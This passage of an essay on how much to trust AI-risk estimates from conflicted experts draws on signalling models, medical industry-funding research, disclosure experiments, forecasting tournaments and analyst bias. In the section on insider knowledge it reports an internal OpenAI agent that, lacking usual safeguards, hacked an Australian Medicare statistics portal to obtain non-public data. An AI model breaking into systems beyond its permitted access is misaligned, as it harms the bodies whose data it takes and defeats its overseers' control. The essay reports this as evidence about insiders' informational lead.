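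In a simple version, danger is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The reader wants to act on the true score, but the adviser wants him to act on a score ten points lower. If he added ten to whatever she said, she would subtract 20 from the true score, and if he added 20, she would subtract 30. She would always subtract ten more than he adds, so he can't believe any exact score she gives.

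She can still truthfully tell him whether the score is above or below 70. If she says "below", he acts on 35, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", he acts on 85. At a score of exactly 70, she wants him to act on 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. She prefers 35 when the score is lower and 85 when it is higher, so she has no reason to mislead him. If their aims differed by five points instead of ten, she could credibly tell him which of three ranges the score is in, with boundaries at about 53 and 87. If they differed by 25 points or more, she could tell him nothing useful.

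Shifting an estimate by the size of its bias is less reliable when the source may react to the correction. A bathroom scale's error doesn't change when its owner starts correcting for it, and an employee who sincerely believes a figure that is too low won't change it for that reason either. But a spokesman who deliberately understates the danger may change his figure once readers start correcting it, so a reader would do better to treat his 4% as meaning "on the low side" than to turn it into a precise 8%.

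Adding a politically aligned adviser doesn't necessarily help. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser.

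Advisers are less able to mislead if they can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines this case. Suppose everyone knows that a lab ran ten safety tests and wants to look safe. If it publishes seven, a sceptical reader assumes that the other three went as badly as possible. The lab therefore gains by publishing any result better than that, and hiding the rest doesn't help because the reader already assumes the worst. The reader learns all ten results from a single biased source, but he has to know what the lab wants and which tests it could have published.

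Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough for a reader who lacks that knowledge. It can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. But critics of AI labs can't reveal the results of tests they have never seen, so they can't expose everything the labs omit.

### When the direction is unknown

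All of these results except Li's assume the reader knows which way the adviser leans. Suppose he believes an adviser leans towards reassurance when she leans towards alarm. She says "dangerous", and he concludes the chance of danger is 86% when it should be 33%. If he had treated her as neutral, he would have said 50%.

Suppose he knows that she is biased but thinks the two directions equally likely. On average, such an adviser says "dangerous" 74% of the time when it is true and 26% of the time when it isn't. He should then put the chance of danger at 42% if she says "dangerous" and 8% if she says "safe". Both figures are closer to his original 20% than the neutral adviser's 50% and 6%, so he should give her advice less weight whichever answer she gives. He can no longer give her extra credit for speaking against her interest, because he doesn't know what her interest is.

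Her alarm should also change his view of her. An adviser who leans towards alarm says "dangerous" about five times as often as one who leans towards reassurance, so after hearing it he should be 84% sure that she is the alarmist. He should give her alarm more weight than a neutral adviser's only if he was at least 71% sure beforehand that she leaned towards reassurance. Few outsiders could be that sure about a lab executive, because some of an executive's interests favour alarm and others favour reassurance.

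Asking more experts may not solve the problem. The economist Thordal-Le Quement modelled a decision-maker who pays to consult experts one at a time. Some experts are unbiased and the others all want to push the decision in the same direction, but the decision-maker can't tell which are which. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, and the decision-maker can end up worse off when more experts are available.

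## What has medicine learned about experts with industry ties?

Medical researchers usually know which way a biased expert would lean on a new drug, because the manufacturer wants it to look safe and effective. They also have thousands of trials to compare, so they have been able to measure how findings differ when a company pays for the research and to test some of the obvious remedies.

### Trials that companies pay for

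The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers, last updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions agreed less often with their results, evidently because some authors overstated how favourable their findings were.

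Checking these studies for the usual faults would not have revealed the cause. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard tests of method and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes a 2010 analysis in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. This gap doesn't prove that money changes results, since a company may mainly fund trials of drugs it already has good reason to believe in. The industry trials also tended to come later in a drug's development, when researchers knew more about whether it worked.

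*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial. It was the most effective drug in its trial about 67% of the time with that involvement, compared with 39% without it.

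Most of this effect came from selective publication. Suppose a drug is no better than its rival, and its maker runs ten flawless trials, of which five favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only one of the others, readers will see five trials out of six favour the drug. Nobody could discover the bias by examining the six published trials. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the sponsorship effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register a trial publicly before starting it, so that outsiders could notice if the results never appeared. Other practices in medicine were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

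The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In recent heart-disease trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the reported benefit. But 88% of those trials had industry funding, which left few others for comparison. In cancer research, *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found that analyses combining several studies were more likely to favour a treatment if they or their authors had received related industry money.

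### Reviews and recommendations

The largest known effect of affiliation comes from reviews of a whole literature. Reviewers decide which studies to trust and what they add up to, so they have much more room for judgment than researchers running a trial, who have to count how many patients recovered.

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. The odds of reaching that conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties, after allowing for the review's quality, topic, year and peer review. If an independent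 author had a 10% chance of finding passive smoking harmless, an author with industry ties would have a 91% chance. The confidence interval is very wide, but even its lower end (16 times) would imply a chance of about 65%.

Selection may explain part of the difference, because a tobacco company could choose a reviewer who already doubted the danger. But selection can't fully explain every case. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an industry-funded review whose conclusions about smoke changed before publication. The tobacco industry was also an extreme case, because few industries have had so much to lose from one scientific conclusion. The European Environment Agency published an account of the industry's strategy, which included funding supportive research, suppressing unwelcome findings and trying to change scientific standards.

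Ordinary medical advice shows a smaller difference. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined studies of four kinds of document. They calculated how much more often a document recommended a drug or device if its authors had financial conflicts of interest:

| Type of document | Number compared | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
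|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four types | All | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

Each of the separate intervals includes 1, which would mean no difference. Only the combined figure clearly excludes it, and Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to calculate that figure after planning the study. They also warn that 15 of the 21 included studies may have compared documents that differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs for different patients. The evidence favours a real but modest effect. AI risk estimates are more like opinion pieces than drug trials. Opinion pieces have the highest ratio, as one would expect if bias grows with the room for judgment, but that ratio is also the least certain.

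Lisa Bero is a co-author of the Cochrane review, the passive-smoking study and the 2020 review of recommendations. If she and her colleagues made the same mistake in all three, the agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seems. Oostrom's result is valuable partly because an economist reached it independently, using a different method.

### Forms and registers

Medicine's most common remedy is disclosure. Authors declare their interests on a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and journals print the answers. On their form, Nejstgaard and colleagues declared no support for the work, no financial relationships in the previous three years with organisations that might have an interest in it, and no other relationships or activities that could appear to have influenced it. They added that Bero had co-written one of the studies under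 review but had taken no part in selecting or assessing studies.

Disclosure forms depend on authors to fill them in and journals to print them, and many guidelines have appeared without one. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines with 254 authors. Only one guideline included a statement of interests, which covered three of its four authors. The investigators found conflicts for another 132 authors, bringing the total to just over half. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

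A 2010 US law requires makers of drugs and devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the figures in a searchable register called Open Payments. Journalists and patients can compare a doctor's own statement with what the companies reported. But they can't tell from the register whether a consulting fee changed the doctor's mind or whether the company hired her because she already liked its drug.

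### What doctors do with a disclosure

Disclosure helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested this by sending American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied the funding statement and also randomly varied each trial's quality, through features such as its size, its blinding and how many patients dropped out.

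The internists trusted the rigorous trials more than the sloppy ones. But if a summary mentioned industry funding, they rated the trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad.

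The researchers disliked this result. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a Harvard institute for health law, they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not on who paid for it. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, agreed in an editorial titled "Believe the data". A commentator for the journal, however, thought past events had given the doctors reason to be sceptical.

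The doctors were wrong to rate a trial's methods lower because of its funder, since identical methods are equally rigorous whoever funds them. But they had good reason to be less confident in the drug, because the company may have run other trials and withheld them, however rigorous the published one was. That risk is smaller if the company registered all its trials in advance and reported every one, so a doctor should discount the trial less in that case.

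The experiment may exaggerate how sceptical doctors are at work. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the 269 participants knew that the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosures. Some may have given the answers they thought a careful doctor should give. Oostrom estimates that American doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer psychiatric prescriptions if people discounted sponsored results properly, though she calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

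### What disclosure does to the adviser

The adviser may also change her advice once she has disclosed a conflict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Each volunteer received advice from someone with better information about the jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and in one version they had to tell the guesser so.

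The advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed the conflict. The guessers adjusted for the conflict, but by too little, and they earned less than guessers who had received no warning. Suppose a jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20 and the guesser settles on $19. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the guesser subtracts $3 to reach $21. She subtracts more than she did without disclosure, but her guess is $3 too high instead of $1 too high.

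Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, much like the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, who lowers her figure further when she expects the listener to raise it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a second motive that the model leaves out. People usually hold back from misleading others, but disclosure can weaken that restraint because the listener has had fair warning. In a follow-up experiment, participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. When advisers expected a correction, many of those who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down for fear that listeners would dismiss it.

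In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers replaced the coins with houses in Pittsburgh, asked people to guess the selling prices, and got the same main result.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would win something only if the chooser took the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers accepted if the conflict was secret and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable turning it down because a refusal would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They resisted more often if they could choose in private or had time to think. An official may feel this pressure when meeting a lab executive,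 though not when reading a table of risk estimates alone.

### Later experiments

Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure works better, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting the client first.

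Cain and Banker are unconvinced because they think these experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers almost exactly what the true value was, so those who exaggerated often gave figures they knew to be impossible, and the feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the listener could choose to impose a penalty, and any adviser who had given bad advice then paid it automatically. The advisers in the original coin-jar experiment knew only a broad range of plausible values, so they could exaggerate while telling themselves they were being honest. Cain and Banker think real conflicts of interest in medicine mostly affect people who sincerely believe their own advice.

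Cain helped run the original experiments, so his reputation benefits if their results hold up. His criticism still seems right about experts on AI risk. Honest people give estimates from well under 1% to more than 50%, and nobody can show that any of them is impossible, so an expert can drift from 10% to 5% and still be sincere.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

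Listeners judge advice from someone with a conflict of interest somewhat better when they can compare advisers. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people took conflicted advice almost at face value when they heard it on its own, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser with no conflict. The comparison helped only if both pieces of advice arrived together, labels showed whether each adviser had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was obviously biased. Readers of AI risk estimates would struggle to find an adviser with no conflict.

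### Keeping conflicted experts off panels

Institutions can remove conflicts of interest instead of disclosing them. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, recommended that groups writing clinical guidelines generally exclude people with conflicts. If a group couldn't manage without their expertise, it should choose a chair with no conflict, keep conflicted members to a small minority, and bar them from discussing, drafting or voting on the recommendations their interests affected. The Institute also recommended that groups refuse direct funding from companies.

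Many organisations adopted rules like these without following them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline panel to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most panel members disclosed financial relationships with medical companies. Some of those relationships may have fallen outside the organisation's own definition of a conflict, but probably not all of them did.

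The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice from outside committees when it decides whether to approve a drug. Federal law bars members from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the FDA grants a waiver because it needs their expertise. This lets officials weigh a member's expertise against her financial interest, but they also have to judge how much they need her.

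Excluding experts with conflicts of interest matters most when the vote is close. Suppose a committee has 12 members, four of whom have conflicts. If each independent member has a 50% chance of voting for a drug, and a conflict raises that by a fifth to 60%, the expected number of votes in favour rises from 6 to 6.4. That could change the outcome when the committee is evenly divided, but rarely otherwise. Excluding the four members also deprives the committee of their expertise, which matters little if a dozen other people know the subject equally well, but a lot if one of the four ran the only relevant trial.

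### Specialists who inform but don't vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to decide whether a substance can cause cancer. It has a rule for experts with conflicts of interest, which is meant to let the groups use their knowledge without the influence of those conflicts. *Scientific Integrity* (2025), a policy paper from UCSF PRHE, a University of California programme that favours stricter control of chemicals, describes the rule.

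Before IARC invites anyone, candidates declare their financial interests, employment, consulting work and research support, as well as non-financial interests such as public statements about the subject of the meeting. People without conflicts can join the working group. Someone with a conflict may attend as an "invited specialist" if she has critical knowledge. She can contribute to the discussions, but she can't take part in the evaluation or draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data.

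IARC also gives the role of invited specialist to scientists with ties outside industry. When it assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, the specialist was receiving a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

UCSF's Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment wants the US Environmental Protection Agency to copy the model of letting specialists with industry ties attend but not vote. It argues that this loses little scientific quality because the best-qualified people are still present. This is plausible, although a persuasive specialist can influence the people who do vote. The model works best if specialists bring information that the voters can check for themselves, such as how a laboratory measured a dose.

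Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses patient groups in a similar way when it decides which medicines are worth funding. Patients and the experts they nominate describe what a disease is like to live with, which NICE could hardly learn elsewhere. Some of the groups receive money from companies whose drugs NICE is assessing. Parvanova and Gentilini, in *UK’s NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest*, call patient groups essential but want NICE to disclose the groups' conflicts of interest better.

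### The "new McCarthyism"

Some scientists think all these rules are unfair. In 1993 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called the preoccupation with conflicts of interest "the new McCarthyism in science". He thought readers should judge research on its merits, and that labelling it with the author's funding invites them to dismiss it through guilt by association.

Rothman's complaint applies to a critic who rejects a sound trial because a company paid for it. But he assumes that readers can see a trial's merits, and publication bias can hide the evidence they need to judge them. Knowing who funded a trial gives readers a reason to ask whether there were other trials that weren't published.

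Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for NEJM, made a different objection in a three-part series in 2015. She argued that people were more indignant about company money than the evidence of harm to patients justified. Doctors and companies often develop good treatments together, and strict rules can discourage that work or keep the most knowledgeable people off panels. Two of the journal's former editors were among those who publicly disagreed.

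Rosenbaum was right that bias in published findings isn't the same as harm to patients. If a sponsored trial overstates how well a good drug works, doctors may still be right to prescribe it. Oostrom's later results give more reason to worry about bias in the findings, but they measure reported effectiveness, not what happened to patients afterwards. Neither side has a comparably good measure of what medicine loses when an expert stays away.

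### Do beliefs and careers count as conflicts?

Career interests and attachment to a theory can distort an expert's judgment, as money can. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* describes how members of a guideline panel can advance their careers by citing their own research, and quotes a warning that people who have built their careers on a theory will resist giving it up. Medical researchers disagree about whether to treat such interests as conflicts of interest.

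Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that non-financial interests should not count as conflicts of interest. Everyone has beliefs, training and a personal history, they said, so calling all of these conflicts would make the term useless and distract people from money. It could also lead panels to exclude people for who they are. They preferred to deal with such interests in other ways, such as choosing panels with a range of views. Miriam Wiersma and colleagues replied in 2018 that beliefs and ambitions can also distort judgments and harm patients, so leaving them out of the rules is dangerous.

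UCSF PRHE also argues that if several members of a committee have ties to chemical manufacturers, their errors will all tend to favour the manufacturers. Personal beliefs and the desire for glory could push members in different directions, so those errors may partly cancel out.

Whether the biases of a panel's members cancel out depends on who the members are. Radiologists perform and interpret breast scans, so their professional interests presumably all favour screening, and the biases of a panel made up entirely of radiologists would be unlikely to cancel out. In the one study of this kind that Nejstgaard and colleagues found, guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. The study covered only 12 guidelines, so the difference could be due to chance.

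The same is true of a panel drawn from AI safety organisations, or from researchers who have spent years calling the danger science fiction. Bero and Grundy's remedy of including people who disagree is still the better one for beliefs, because a panel can't recruit people who know the subject well and have no opinion about it. Excluding everyone who had ever published a risk estimate would leave very few experts.

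IARC's procedure is a workable compromise. Candidates must declare their public positions, but the agency decides case by case whether a declared interest should limit their role. Even people who oppose calling beliefs conflicts of interest sometimes treat them that way, as when Bero took no part in the assessments in the 2020 review.

### What carries over to AI risk

Readers can't use medicine's figures to decide how much to adjust an AI risk estimate. If a lab employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 4%, multiplying her odds by 88, the odds ratio from the passive-smoking reviews, would give an absurd 79%. That ratio compares how often two groups of authors reached a yes-or-no verdict about tobacco, and it doesn't measure how far a salary moves anyone's probability estimate. Readers can't assume the bias runs in the same direction either, because a drug company nearly always wants its drug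 to look good, while an AI lab has some reasons to make its product look dangerous.

Medical researchers could measure bias by using patients' recovery as a common standard. Forecasts of human extinction have no such standard, so nobody can calculate the average error of forecasts by staff at AI labs or safety organisations.

Safety tests of AI models resemble drug trials more closely than risk estimates do. A lab and an outside group could run the same test on the same model, and after enough repetitions researchers would know whether labs report better results than outsiders do. If labs also registered each test before running it, people could see which results were missing. Both steps would help correct the evidence that experts use to estimate risk.

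## Do people inside AI companies know more, and forecast better?

Lab employees know about results that their labs haven't yet published. A reader who discounts an employee's estimate may therefore lose information that no other expert can supply. The size of that loss depends on what the employee knows and whether it makes her a better forecaster.

### What insiders see first

Lab employees may use a new model for months before the public can. They can read internal test results, including some the company never releases, and they hear about accidents before officials do. Some also know training plans, such as how much computing power the next model will get, which helps them predict what it will be able to do.

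A break-in at an Australian government website shows how long such a lead can last. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

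The public therefore learned of the event roughly 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI seems not to have known for most of that time, so staff who had heard from the security team were ahead of the public by about six weeks, and other staff had no advantage. An insider's lead depends on the company looking for problems and telling its staff what it finds.

OpenAI's staff evidently knew less about how the government would respond. They sent their warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency had also failed to detect the break-in. An Australian official could probably have predicted these failures better than an OpenAI engineer.

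### Capabilities and coping

People inside AI companies have a clear advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do. They also know how well current alignment methods (techniques for making AI systems do what their developers intend) work on current models, including unreleased ones. This helps them forecast whether people will cope with AI's capabilities, but their advantage shrinks the further ahead they look, because nobody has tried those methods on far more capable systems. They have no obvious advantage in predicting what governments, hospitals or rival companies will do.

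Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance of extremely capable AI by some date and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, or 6% overall. A lab employee who has seen the next model puts the first figure at 60%, but she trusts her colleagues' safety work and puts the second at 5%, or 3% overall. The outsider would halve his estimate if he adopted her overall figure, but double it to 12% if he adopted only her capability forecast, which is the part she knows more about.

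Experts on a danger can misjudge it because they don't know what current AI models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

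By the experts' own reasoning, then, 1.5% was a better estimate than 0.3%. Anyone who knew what o3 could do could have corrected them without knowing any biology. But the experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the extra risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. AI engineers don't learn at work whether legislators will pass such a law.

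### Forecasts of AI progress

Lab leaders expected much faster progress than the experts on the LEAP panel did. In the panel's first report, by Murphy and colleagues in November 2025, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI would stay close to its current level until 2030. The experts' median forecast was that the best AI system in 2030 would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% on the three tiers of problems the question covered.

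The panel's next survey, in November and December 2025, gave an early indication of who was right. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

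A reader's comment beneath the article qualifies this. The problem set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total, two fewer than GPT-5.2. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the highest score and a model had already scored 33%, but the result is less dramatic than a five-year error suggests.

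Another forecast was almost reached while the survey was still open. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, the organisation that measures these times, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An employee who had worked with the model could have known that 1.5 hours was out of date without much forecasting skill.

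These results suggest that lab leaders were right to expect faster progress than the panel did, but they don't confirm the leaders' dates. If the panel predicts human-level AI in 15 years, the leaders predict it in two, and it arrives in six, both groups are wrong. It is too early to grade most of the leaders' forecasts of human-level AI.

Some of their short-term forecasts have missed their deadlines. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, the share across the industry was far lower. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, which makes the forecast hard to grade fairly. LEAP avoids this problem by defining the terms of each question in advance. Lab leaders' forecasts may also be partly salesmanship, even when they later look accurate.

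None of this tests whether ordinary lab employees forecast better than outsiders, because few of LEAP's panellists came from frontier labs. To measure the value of inside knowledge, someone would have to score lab staff and outsiders on the same questions.

### Does accuracy go with higher risk estimates?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the best evidence on this, because its 169 participants forecast both near-term events and catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had almost identical accuracy overall.

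Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

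On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts did forecast better, but the four questions aren't independent tests of that. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which affected every answer.

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilo in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own technology. If so, AI experts did better partly because AI happened to be a field where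 optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

Experience may help too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a forecasting experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In the second year, machine learning researchers became better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they stated came closer to how often the events happened, while superforecasters continued to underestimate how well AI would do on benchmarks. But in the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Correcting for the superforecasters' 2022 underestimates would now make their forecast even earlier.

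When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individual tournament participants, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The tournament data therefore do not support trusting AI experts' much higher estimates of extinction on the grounds that the experts have been more accurate about AI than superforecasters.

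This comparison used fairly few questions, and they covered energy and weapons as well as AI, so it could have missed a link between being right about AI in particular and worrying about it. Even if that link were strong, accuracy about AI's capabilities would not establish accuracy about catastrophe. For example, a person could correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal without knowing whether a government can contain a dangerous system.

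On average, individual forecasters' scores were no better than those of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A reader who excludes a whole group should therefore be fairly confident that its members' errors outweigh the benefit of having more forecasts to combine.

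### When the people with better access gave worse advice

Financial analysts' records provide a direct test of whether inside knowledge outweighs a conflict of interest, because share prices show within a year or two whose advice was good. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale. The bank examines the company closely beforehand, so its analysts may know more about the company than anyone else outside it. But the bank also earns large fees from the company and hopes to manage its next sale, so its analysts have a reason to praise the shares.

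Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether superior information or conflict of interest had the stronger influence on underwriters' analysts. They followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the year after a recommendation, shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by other analysts by an average of 18 percentage points, after allowing for company size. They should have done better if the underwriters' analysts were using superior information.

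| Shares with a "buy" recommendation from | Average change in the month before | Average change when announced | Median change in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underwriter's analysts | −1.6% | +2.7% | −11.6% |
| Other analysts | +4.1% | +4.4% | +3.5% |

The first column suggests that underwriters' analysts stepped in to support falling shares. The second shows that investors were already somewhat suspicious, since prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation. But they were not suspicious enough, because the shares did poorly afterwards.

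Differences in skill can't explain the gap. Michaely and Womack compared each brokerage firm's recommendations for companies it had underwritten with its recommendations for other companies. At 12 of the 14 firms, the recommendations for other companies did better. If underwriting made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

Selection could still explain the biased recommendations. When several banks value a company honestly, the bank with the highest valuation may win the business, and it has probably overestimated. Its analysts would then recommend the shares sincerely. Michaely and Womack couldn't rule this out from the prices, so they polled 26 finance professionals, of whom 23 blamed the conflict of interest. These included 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had no reason to make their own profession look bad. But Michaely and Womack had already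 told respondents in the questionnaire that the recommendations were biased, and the answers are only opinions about the cause.

*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their praise conveyed favorable inside information that companies were reluctant to state directly because securities law made them liable for what they said. That could be true of some companies, but if it had been the main effect, the underwriters' recommendations should have outperformed everyone else's.

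The analysts did have useful knowledge, but they didn't always share it with the public. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes earlier research on analysts who published overly optimistic recommendations for small investors while giving useful information to fund managers they knew. Jacob Coxon makes a similar claim about AI executives, that they are more frightened in private than in the press. A policymaker who discounts an executive's public estimate may still have good reason to talk to him privately.

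The same analyst can be biased in different directions. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) reports that the affiliated analysts who made the most positive recommendations also made the most negative forecasts of company earnings. A low forecast helps a company's managers because it is easier to beat. The analysts differed widely from one another, but each tended to keep the same habits over time. This favours judging individuals by their own records where those exist, since an adjustment based only on the employer treats honest and strategic analysts alike.

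### Who makes the adjustment?

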